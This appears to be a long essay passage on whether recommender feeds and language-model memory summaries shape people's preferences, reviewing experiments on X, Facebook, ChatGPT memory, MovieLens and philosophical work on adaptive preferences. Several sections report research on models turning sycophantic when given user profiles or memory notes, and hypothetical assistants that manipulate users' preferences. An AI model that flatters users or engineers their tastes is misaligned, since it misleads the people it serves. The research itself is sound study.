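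Experiments on a video site built to resemble YouTube found something similar over much shorter periods. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported results from almost 9,000 people who received recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards one side of an issue such as gun control or the minimum wage. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's opinions. But participants used an unfamiliar site for a short time, so the experiments don't show the effects of years of personalised recommendations.

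### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. About 5,000 people took part and answered surveys before and after, according to the University of St.Gallen. The researchers also recorded what appeared in participants' feeds and which accounts they followed. According to Bocconi University, the researchers worked independently of X and paid participants to keep to their assigned setting.

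People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions on policy priorities and current political events became more conservative. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X’s ‘For You’ Algorithm Skews Exposure Right* reports that these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favoured. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other side did not detectably change. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift in opinion.

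Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that this asymmetry was the result that surprised them most. They explain it by the accounts that people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow, and it favoured conservative posts and political activists over traditional news outlets. People exposed to it began to follow conservative activist accounts, and those who switched the algorithm off kept following such accounts.

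A follow list is a preference record, and on X it determines the chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Posts from any activist account that a person followed under the algorithm would therefore keep appearing after she switched to the chronological feed. The abstract of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* states that continued following helps explain the asymmetry. One online summary of the paper goes further and describes these accounts as continuing to dominate people's feeds.

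Suppose the host follows a dozen vegetarian cooks during her friend's visit because an algorithm suggested them. Switching to a chronological feed will not bring back the mix of recipes she saw before the visit. She will still see the cooks' posts, and they may make up a larger share of her feed, because it no longer adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow.

The follow list is a plausible explanation for the missing reversal, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Each person kept one setting for the seven weeks, so nobody switched the algorithm on and then off during the experiment. Those who switched it off had already used it for varying lengths of time, and may have differed from those who had preferred a chronological feed. Their opinions might also have persisted regardless of which accounts they followed, since people who have come to see crime as the main issue can keep that view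 without daily reminders. Restoring the earlier follow lists of a random half of those who switched off would have tested the explanation.

A feedback loop should push different people in different directions, with a gardener seeing more gardening and a socialist more socialism. But on X, the average shift was towards the side that the feed favoured. The shift in opinion therefore seems to reflect what the algorithm promoted more than what each user's record contained. The record may matter mainly afterwards, by preserving the new sources.

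### How much the null results rule out

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram substantially changed the feeds of large numbers of real users. They are good evidence that altering a feed for a few months does not transform most adults' political attitudes. They are also evidence against the expectation that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation within an election season.

However, three months is short compared with the years many participants had already spent on these platforms. Most adults also form their party loyalties long before any experiment begins, and a presidential campaign surrounds them with political messages from other sources. Like the host's taste for roast chicken, such loyalties are unlikely to change when the display does. The X results fit this pattern, since opinions about priorities and current events changed while party loyalty did not.

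Switching an algorithm off is also a different test from switching it on, because it may not undo effects the algorithm has already had on users' attitudes or follow lists. Facebook and Instagram users who received a chronological feed kept their friends and the accounts they followed, many of which they may have found through years of suggestions. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect but switching it on did, which makes such lasting effects a serious possibility.

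This argument needs separate evidence that starting exposure changes people, because anyone can explain away a null result by proposing that the effect happened years ago. X provides some of that evidence, but only for one platform in one period. Facebook ranked different content in a different year, so it may not have changed its users in the same way before 2020.

Experiments that assign individuals at random may also miss effects on whole communities. If only a few of a person's friends receive a new feed, most of the posts she sees will still come from people with the old one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports from a system-wide analysis that a chronological feed consistently made online debate less segregated. But segregation describes who interacts with whom, so a change in it doesn't show that anyone's preferences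 changed.

### The record apart from the algorithm

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the stored record. A recommender combines a record with an algorithm that uses it, and the researchers usually changed the algorithm's output while leaving the record in place:

| Service | Difference between the groups | Role of the record | Closest measure to a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Podcasts based on music history or on popularity | Guided recommendations in one group only | Podcast streams |
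| Netflix | Improving or frozen recommender | Present in both groups | Thumbs ratings |
| MovieLens | Which highly predicted films the site recommended | The same user's record for all films | Expected ratings |
| Facebook and Instagram | Ranked or chronological feed | Follow lists remained | Political attitudes |
| X | Ranked or chronological feed | Follow lists remained and could grow | Political opinions |

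The Spotify experiment comes closest, because Spotify used listening history to choose podcasts for one group and not for the other. But it also had to use a different method to choose the second group's podcasts, so an effect of the personalised list could come from the history, the method or both.

Using a model of Netflix viewing, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing the current recommender with a popularity ranking, which ignores individual histories, would reduce engagement by 12%. Replacing it with matrix factorisation, an older method that gives each viewer a numerical profile, would reduce engagement by only 4%. Keeping individual records, even with an older algorithm, seems to account for about two-thirds of the current recommender's advantage over a popularity ranking. But these figures are estimates of how much people would watch. The model infers viewers' tastes from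 their histories, so it can't be used to estimate what those tastes would have been if Netflix had kept no history.

Researchers can vary the record more freely when the users are automated accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) analysed 18 such accounts on Twitter around the 2022 midterm elections. Half of them built their follow lists from the platform's suggestions. The design was meant to separate the effect of the follow list from any feedback loop between recommendations and a user's reactions.

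In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts on YouTube to measure how long a viewing history affects recommendations. They gave the accounts the histories of real people who watched strongly partisan videos, and then had them watch moderate ones. The recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, whatever the earlier history, while those on the homepage changed more gradually. Because automated accounts have no tastes, the experiment shows how a record affects what users are shown, but not whether that exposure changes what they like.

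The equivalent experiment with human users would keep the algorithm constant and change the record, for instance by erasing part of it for a random group. An experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, published by Tianshu Sun and colleagues in 2024, came close by withholding personal data from the recommender for some customers. But it measured outcomes such as clicks and purchases, which would fall if the suggestions became less relevant, even if nobody's taste had changed.

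## Summaries written by language models

The recommender experiments changed what people saw and mostly left their clicks, ratings and follow lists in place. A preference summary adds a step in which a language model turns those records, or a conversation, into sentences about the person.

### How a request becomes a trait

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide a memory system into a part that extracts short notes from a conversation, a part that retrieves them later, and a part that puts them into the model's input. Dividing the work a little more finely gives five steps, which the host's week can illustrate:

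1. *Extract.* A model reads the conversation and picks out details that might be useful later. The host has written that a vegetarian friend is staying and that she needs seven dinners. The model may pick out the dinners and ignore the friend, who isn't the user.
2. *Compress.* The model turns what it picked out into a short sentence. "Asked for seven vegetarian dinners" becomes "prefers vegetarian cooking".
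3. *Store.* The system saves the sentence, sometimes after merging it with older ones. If the host once asked how to fry tofu, the merged note might be "eats mostly vegetarian food".
4. *Retrieve.* When she asks about Tuesday's dinner, the software looks for notes that are close in meaning to her question.
5. *Insert.* The system adds those notes to the model's input, often under a heading that presents them as things it knows about the user.

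The second step turns the host's one-time request into a trait. After that, the note looks exactly like one about a lifelong vegetarian, and the system can't recover the mention of the friend without going back to the original conversation.

Retrieval can add a different error, because a note may concern the same topic as a question without applying to it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help her sleep. The system retrieves the preference because it also concerns music, and the assistant may then suggest fast tracks.

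### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Dash and colleagues examined these steps in real accounts. Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested their data under European data-protection law and donated it to the researchers, who found 2,050 memory entries in 65 of the accounts. In the conversations that produced entries, about one message in eleven led ChatGPT to save something.

84 of the entries (4%) followed a message containing an instruction such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found almost the same share in a larger set of entries.

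An entry that nobody requested can still be accurate. The finding that 84% of entries had a direct basis in users' words comes from comparing each entry's words with the user's whole history, including earlier memories. The match was 47% when entries were compared with only the message that triggered them. Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may help to form new ones, which would be a small feedback loop inside the record. But a longer text also contains more matching words by chance. The overlap also hardly changes, except in the shortest entries, when a single word such as "likes" turns a request into a preference.

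The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate how well the user's history supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this entry as weakly supported. Most people would probably make the same guess as ChatGPT, though, and the host's note relies on a guess of the same kind.

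About half of the entries described a mental state, and 73% of those recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. Dash and colleagues treat desires as lasting and emotions as fleeting, and conclude that ChatGPT mostly stores lasting things. However, some desires are brief, such as a craving for noodles, and their categories don't show how many of the recorded desires had already passed when ChatGPT wrote them down.

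### Summaries that users can read and edit

OpenAI says its first memory system, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. The donated accounts suggest that the cue was seldom an instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that these saved notes went out of date, and Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company as saying they could also contradict one another.

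In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing them with a system that works in the background, combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The system was released first to paying users in the United States, and *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that free users would follow within weeks.

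Such revision would help the host if the system had recorded that her friend was visiting for a week. A note reading only "prefers vegetarian cooking" contains nothing that could expire. The new system draws on past chats, so it could in principle find the mention of the friend's visit, but OpenAI's examples all involve facts with an obvious end date.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's own test scores. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI's example of adherence is giving vegetarian suggestions to a vegetarian who asks for help with meals. An assistant that suggested lentils to the host would pass this kind of test, because the stored preference counts as correct. A wrong note also has more effect when an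 assistant follows its notes more closely.

OpenAI's Singapore example also shows how a stored preference can change what a person encounters. Without memory, ChatGPT recommends several hawker centres, large halls of food stalls. With memory, it recommends restaurants that take reservations for the first night, and describes hawker centres as worth visiting but not ideal for the traveller's seating preferences. That may be good advice, but it makes the traveller a little less likely to discover that they like hawker centres.

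Users can correct the new summary, but according to OpenAI's help pages, it may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on, and choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. ChatGPT may also list the sources of a personalised answer below it. That list could be more useful to the host than the summary, because a link from the lentil stew to a chat about her friend's visit would remind her where the idea came from.

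Claude's users can edit its memory too. Google's Gemini can draw on a person's web searches as well as her chats, as Jain, Park and colleagues note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), so searches she made for other people may also affect its answers. Recommenders have also begun to show people their profiles. Instagram's Your Algorithm lists a user's inferred interests and lets her ask for more or less of each. Spotify's Taste Profile lets listeners see and correct its record of their tastes. Both services use these corrections to choose what to recommend next, so an edit can start a new round of the feedback loop.

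### Eight weeks of editing on MovieLens

A trial on MovieLens provides the most detailed evidence of how people treat such summaries. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave users a page with separate descriptions of their recent likes, their long-term likes, and their dislikes. The trial ran from late March to late May 2025 and covered 1,775 active users, meaning people who had logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2024.

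For the long-term text, the system took the top and bottom quarters of each person's ratings and grouped the films by tags that other users had given them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote one sentence about each group. If a disliked group closely resembled a liked one, the system removed the disliked one to avoid contradictions. The summary for a person who loves some horror films and hates others could therefore leave out the sentence about the ones she hates.

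Once a user had added enough new ratings, the system rewrote her summary, giving the model her earlier edits as context. MovieLens did not use the summaries to recommend films, so they could influence users only by being read.

Only 216 people (12%) edited their summaries, 120 of them once and 96 more than once. The researchers compared the edited text with the original and counted a passage as removed if little of its meaning remained. These users removed more than half of the text about dislikes but kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-term likes. They often reworded the text about recent interests without removing it.

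The text about dislikes probably fared badly because low ratings are hard to interpret. One summary included the sentence "Movies that feature Michael Caine often evoke a sense of dislike." A person may give low ratings to several of Caine's films without disliking Caine. Someone who rates generously may even have liked most of the quarter of films she rated lowest.

Before the trial, three researchers had compared 100 sets of summaries with the groups of films they were based on and judged 98% faithful. A summary could pass this check and still be wrong about the person if the ratings were misleading or the system had misinterpreted them. One participant explained that they rated films they had watched with other people, so the ratings didn't reflect their own taste. The host's requests misled her assistant in much the same way.

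These figures describe only the people who chose to edit. Users with accurate summaries had less reason to edit them, so the average summary may have been better than the edited ones. But many people with poor summaries may never have opened the page.

Sun and colleagues offered the page to every eligible user, so they had no randomised control group. They compared users who edited once, more than once or not at all, and adjusted for how each had used the site in the previous eight weeks. Users who edited once viewed 226% more films than those who didn't edit, and rated 63% more. The differences between the groups explained only about 2% of the variation between users in viewing, and less for everything else.

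Editing may not have caused even these differences, because someone who is about to spend more time on films is also more likely to edit her profile. The paper describes the 1,559 non-editors as people who only read their summaries, but opening the page was voluntary, so some of them may never have seen their summaries.

The paper is inconsistent about the variety of films people viewed. According to its results section, people who edited once viewed less varied films than non-editors did, while people who edited repeatedly showed no difference. According to its discussion section, however, editors viewed more varied films. The reported statistics support the results section, but they can't show that reading a summary narrowed anyone's viewing, because the groups' viewing already differed in variety before the trial began.

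### Why people might stop editing

Rewording and pruning peaked in the second week of the trial and then declined. Sun and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the summaries and users' views of their own interests were converging. The summaries could have moved towards users' views, since the system used people's edits when it rewrote the text. Users could also have shifted their views towards the summaries, as people sometimes do with false entries about themselves.

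Or they may have lost interest. A pop-up message announced the page at each person's first login during the trial, so frequent visitors would have seen it in the first week or two. Many of them probably looked at the page once, fixed what annoyed them and went back to choosing films.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by counting how often people opened the page and by asking them, before and after, to describe their taste without seeing it. If the summaries had improved, people would have kept reading them, and their descriptions would have stayed about the same. If people had adopted the summaries, their descriptions would have moved towards the summaries' original wording, including its errors. If people had lost interest, visits to the page would have fallen along with the edits.

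A fall in edits is informative only if users would still have noticed a mistake. The study could also test this with a deliberate error, for example by adding "dislikes Westerns" in week six to the summaries of people who had rated Westerns highly. People who were still reading carefully would mostly remove it.

### A short profile and a more agreeable model

A summary also affects what the model says to the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, tested whether information about a user makes a model more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked the researchers' chatbot the questions they would normally ask an AI model, sending an average of 90 messages each.

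The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit forum posts where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile that a model had written from those conversations.

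| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with a short profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

In three of the models, a profile containing a few lines about a student had far more effect than everything the student had written. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Some models also became more agreeable after reading long conversations unrelated to the student. The researchers wrote their own prompt to produce the profiles, so commercial memory systems may have different effects.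 Newer models may also behave more like GPT 5.1.

The students also compared explanations of political topics that two of the models had written with and without access to the students' conversations. Access brought the explanations closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately. An accurate record can therefore expose a user to more of what she already thinks, a problem that an inaccurate record would not create.

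### Notes that leave out the correction

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested the commercial memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They had models write short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief and an assistant replied. Each system made notes from the conversation, and a model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

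On moral questions with two possible answers, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 6% of cases after reading the full conversation. It switched in 18% of cases with notes from Zep, 34% with notes from MemOS and 41% with notes from Mem0. Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens, or about 35 words. The notes had much less effect on questions about science and medicine, where switching rates were below 4%. All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory.

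The main cause seems to be that Mem0's notes recorded the user's claims but left out most of the assistant's replies. The switching rate was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (44%) or criticised it (42%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 7%. This suggests that the host could protect herself fairly well by writing "I eat meat, this is for a friend", whereas a remark by the assistant about her guest might never be recorded.

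The way the system presents a record also matters. When Bensal and colleagues gave models the full conversation with only a minimal prompt, the switching rate on moral questions was 12.6%. It rose to 21.4% when they presented the same conversation, word for word, as memories of the user. This fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalise caused part of the effect in the students' profiles.

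The researchers replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. The switching rate fell from 41% to 13%, so shortening the record did not by itself cause the problem. Accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The researchers warn that their summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new and would probably get worse as a user's history grew.

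In another remedy, they relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would stop ignoring them. This halved the switching rate to 20%, but the notes then often attributed the assistant's correction to the user, as if she had held both views at once. A developer who measured only the answers would count the change as an improvement and miss that the notes contained opinions the user had never expressed.

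The conversations were artificial and concerned moral beliefs, not tastes in food. Still, a system that omits the correction when it summarizes a conversation could also omit that the host's request was for a guest. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also tests when models should follow memory. In one comparison, adding notes from a product called SuperMemory reduced a model's accuracy from 74% to 59%.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

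An accurate note can still be irrelevant to a particular question. Feng and colleagues built a test called RPEval to find out whether models can recognize when this is the case. It pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, include it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the whole answer. The researchers told the models to consider whether each preference applied, and compared the models' decisions with those of people given the same choices.

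| | Correct when the preference should be ignored | Correct when it should be one consideration | Correct when it should determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models were much worse at ignoring preferences than at using them. Feng and colleagues add that more capable models did worse at ignoring preferences, but the table doesn't show a clear trend, since the smallest model had the lowest score. These models are no longer the newest, but the eight more recent ones in *PairPref* also tended to use a preference whether or not the situation called for it.

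In one common error, which the researchers call a filter bubble, an assistant limits its answer to the stored preference even though general suggestions would also have been welcome. One such answer does little harm, but repeated ones could hide roast chicken from the host as effectively as a low score in her recipe app.

Their remedy asks the model to work backwards from the user's wording. If i is what the user might want, q is her question and m is the stored memory, then

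P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The last term is how likely she is to want something given the memory alone, and the term before it is how likely she would be to phrase her question this way if she wanted it. Suppose the host's note makes the assistant 70% sure that she wants a vegetarian dinner. A person who wanted one might mention it half the time, so the chance of her asking only "What could I cook on Tuesday?" is 0.5. Suppose that chance is 0.9 for a person who would eat anything. The products are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the probability that she wants a vegetarian dinner falls from 70% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.27), or about 56%.

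The actual method ranks the possibilities instead of calculating such numbers. It resolved about 80% of the failures the researchers had collected from a large commercial assistant. But the host's case shows that careful reasoning only partly makes up for a false note. RPEval assumes every stored preference is true and tests only whether it is relevant.

### Answers with and without the user's memories

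Whether people want assistants to use their memories is a separate question, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) put it to 87 people. Each of them used a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, a model wrote one answer with the person's memories and one without. The person then chose between the two. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to personalise:

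| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant (ordinary) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The gap under the ordinary instruction is small enough to be due to chance. The more informative result is the overall pattern that people liked the personalised answers less as the model personalised more. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 5's answers with memories, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them by 59.5% to 30.7%.

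For each person, the researchers had selected the 15 questions where memories changed the answer most. The figures therefore don't describe everyday use, where many personalised answers may hardly differ from ordinary ones. People also tended to prefer the personalised answer when it was longer or had more headings, so some of their choices had little to do with memory.

Automatic judges chose answers with memories more often than users did. Where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67% of the time and a model built to score answers chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant with such judges could make it mention users' tastes more often than they would like.

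### Looking for a change in the users

These studies give good evidence that summaries can misdescribe people and that models rely on them too much, but very little evidence about whether a summary changes the preferences of the person it describes. Jain and colleagues left open whether people's political beliefs would be affected over time by hearing their own views reflected back. Dana Calacci, one of these researchers, said in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the benefits and risks of long interactions with like-minded models are still unknown.

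The MovieLens trial comes closest to measuring a change. Sun and colleagues asked users in October 2024 to describe their taste in films, and asked again after the trial. They compared the two answers for four people, and the later ones were mostly more specific. One person first wrote about going through phases of different genres, and later mentioned well-acted comedies, suspense, and following a foreign director's work.

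Greater detail doesn't show that anyone's taste had changed. Reading a summary may have given people better words for what they already liked, or they may have found the task easier the second time. In one of the four earlier answers, the person wished for a graph of their ratings instead of describing their taste. All four people had also edited their summaries and then agreed to fill in a survey, which only 26 of the 216 editors did. The paper doesn't report whether their new descriptions were closer than the old ones to what the model had written about them, which would have been the more useful comparison.

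People's judgments can change even without a summary in between. In the study of 87 people, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. When they had first called one answer much better, they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it only slightly better.

With only ten people, these percentages are rough. They also fit two different accounts of what happened. People may have had no settled preference between the answers and formed a new one each time. Or they may have had a stable preference and sometimes chosen the wrong answer by mistake. If they made a mistake with probability e on each occasion, and we ignore ties, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is

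(1 − e)² + e²

With e at 0.2, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, exactly the agreement that the researchers found.

On either account, about a third of the choices changed within three days, although nobody had tried to influence them. Choices between films might be steadier than choices between two pieces of text, but a before-and-after comparison still couldn't separate the effect of a summary from ordinary variation. MovieLens could have separated the two by withholding the page from a random half of its users for the eight weeks, then asking both halves to describe their taste and choose from the same list of films.

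## Judging a preference that a record helped to form

Suppose researchers did show that preference summaries change what people like. That alone would not make the summaries bad, since teachers, friends and cookery books change people's tastes too. Because people form some preferences while answering questions, there is even an argument in a record's defence:

1. On some matters, a person has no ranking of her options until something prompts her to form one.
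2. Every way of prompting her affects the ranking she forms.
3. Some influence on these preferences is therefore unavoidable.
4. It makes no sense to fault something merely for an unavoidable influence.
5. A preference record is one of the things that influence these preferences.
6. So it makes no sense to fault a record merely for influencing them.

The first step is true of the host's choice between vegetable boxes but not of her taste for roast chicken. The experiments with bets and prices support the second step, though some ways of asking affect people much less than others. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept something close to the first four steps. They hold that asking about a preference influences how it forms, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

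The argument fails at the last step. People can't avoid every influence on an unsettled preference, but they can often avoid a particular one. The host had to decide on dinner somehow, but her assistant could have kept no note, or a note that mentioned her friend. A critic still has to explain what is wrong with a record's influence compared with the alternatives. "Manufacture" is not a criticism in itself, since some preferences that records bring about may be good to have.

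### Three cases and four standards

Suppose a listener has never cared for jazz. A music service suggests some based on her profile, and a year later she loves it. She would not have found it without the suggestion.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice. Because of health problems, she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that rule and order fast food.

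In the last case, the host has forgotten whom she cooked for. She reads that she "prefers vegetarian cooking" and believes it. After a year, she ranks lentil stew above roast chicken and says she is happy with her taste.

Many people would accept the listener's new taste, distrust the host's and find Alice's case hard. Four standards might explain why:

| Standard | Listener's love of jazz | Alice's rule against fast food | Host's preference for stew |
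|---|---|---|---|
| What she wanted before | Against | For | Against |
| What she would want if informed | Unclear | Unclear | Against, unless she likes stew anyway |
| What she endorses afterwards | For | Depends on what she comes to endorse | For |
| What she would have wanted without the record | Against | Against | Against |

None of the standards clearly favours the jazz and counts against the stew. Carroll and colleagues met the same difficulty in a mathematical model of an AI system that earns points according to how well a person rates its actions. Those actions can change how she rates things, so the designer has to decide which version of her gives the ratings. The researchers compared eight answers, including close equivalents of these four standards, and found that each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be much use.

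**What she wanted before.** Judging by a user's earlier preferences protects the host, but it would also have kept the listener from jazz and would hold Alice to her rule long after her health recovered. The result also depends on which earlier time is used. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories, which he never wants to see before his conversion but always wants to see afterward. A system that learns Bob's wishes after his conversion will work to keep him converted, even if he later has doubts. The host's assistant similarly began its record during the one week when she wanted vegetarian food.

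Serving someone's earlier wishes can also change them. In another example, which the researchers adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike living as one. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and he will then wish he had not.

**What she would want if informed.** No list of facts about jazz would have made the listener love it. If being informed includes a year of listening, the informed person is the one her profile helped to produce. Alice may know everything about fast food and health and still want healthy food on Monday and a burger on Friday. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that information can't settle cases in which a person's values really change, because the new values need not be more informed or more rational than the old ones.

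The standard works better for the host, because learning that she asked for the recipes on a friend's behalf would correct her false belief about herself. But she might say that she now likes the stew anyway, and more facts would not show whether that matters.

Judging a preference by whether the user later approves of it works well for the listener, but an influence can produce the approval as well as the preference. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to soothe Alice's worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. Her contentment is poor evidence that the assistant did her no harm, and the host's approval of her new taste is no better evidence about the note.

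Bob's case shows how the choice of standard affects what a system learns to do. Each time the system shows him conspiracy theories, it scores −100 by his original ratings and 100 by his converted ones. If Bob rates each exposure as it happens, the running total is −100 after the first, 0 after the second and 100 after the third, so converting him produces a net gain from the third exposure. If only the converted Bob gives ratings, even the first exposure adds points. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement implicitly use ratings given along the way, and that the usual method of training chatbots, on people's judgments of finished answers, resembles using final ratings.

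**What she would have wanted without the record.** This comparison shows whether the record caused a preference, which is why it defines manufacture. It is much less useful for deciding whether the preference is good. Without her profile, the listener would have heard whatever her friends and the radio played, and there is no reason to think those influences have more authority. Without her rule, Alice would probably have kept ordering fast food, which she wrote the rule to prevent.

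Could a system act only when every version of the person would approve? Carroll and colleagues define such a requirement. If π is the system's plan and π₀ is doing nothing, then

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here θ is a way the person might come to evaluate things, and EU_θ is how well she would then expect the plan to turn out. Adding an occasional jazz track to music the listener already likes might pass, but replacing her playlist with jazz probably would not. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes, and the researchers acknowledge that this will often happen.

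Kanwal and Tran would instead let a system try to improve a person's life as long as it stayed within several fixed tolerances. These would limit conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, her later dissatisfaction with how things went, and how far the system could shift her preferences or beliefs. Their formulas don't determine how large the tolerances should be, so somebody still has to decide how much influence to allow.

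### How the preference came about

Another approach is to ask how a person came to want something. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983), begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks them sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him, as it could if satisfying wants were all that mattered. Elster calls a preference formed this way an *adaptive preference*. A recipe app could produce one if it never suggested chicken and the host came to think that she had never much liked it. Her dislike would then be a poor reason for leaving chicken out.

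Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately shapes her wants to fit her situation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts the contrast but finds Elster's explanations of it unsatisfactory. For example, the difference can't just be that character planning is conscious, because people form most preferences unconsciously, including ordinary wishes for food and sleep.

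Colburn's own test is whether the influence is *covert*, which means it explains the preference only while the person is unaware of the influence. Suppose a cinema flashes ice cream advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice, and they make a woman in the audience want ice cream. If she finds out, she may reject the desire or find her own reasons for it, and either way the advertisements will no longer fully explain what she wants.

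This test separates the three cases better than the four standards do. The listener can know that her profile led her to jazz and still love jazz for the music. Alice already knows where her rule came from because she wrote it. The host's preference for the stew can pass or fail, depending on how the record helped to form it. If she likes the stew because she believes she has always preferred vegetarian food, her preference depends on her not knowing where the note came from. If she grew fond of it by eating it often, she could learn about the note and still like it.

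Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguishes the two by their results. He argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. This test might identify the host's new taste as sour grapes at first, but after a year she could have adjusted her other opinions to fit it.

Openness may not be enough either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. It recommends respecting people's *preference-change preferences*, their wishes about what may alter their tastes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) draws on Colburn to rule out manipulation and induced addiction while allowing learning and character planning. It adds that a weak preference-change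 preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Respecting such wishes would help the listener, who could ask for unfamiliar music. But a record might influence these wishes too. Colburn describes Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman, brought up to obey her husband, who wants to be rid of her wish not to wash the dishes. Her upbringing has shaped her wishes about what she should want, so she would approve of its effects.

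### Deciding, describing and aspiring

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), distinguishes discovering one's own attitude from deciding it. If somebody asks the host whether she wants to eat less meat, she could look for evidence, such as her shopping lists and her assistant's note, or she could think about animals, money and flavour and make up her mind. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* summarises his view as the claim that a person can know her own mind with special authority and without inferring it from evidence. Reading a summary of her preferences encourages the host to treat her answer as something to find out, although she is entitled to decide it herself.

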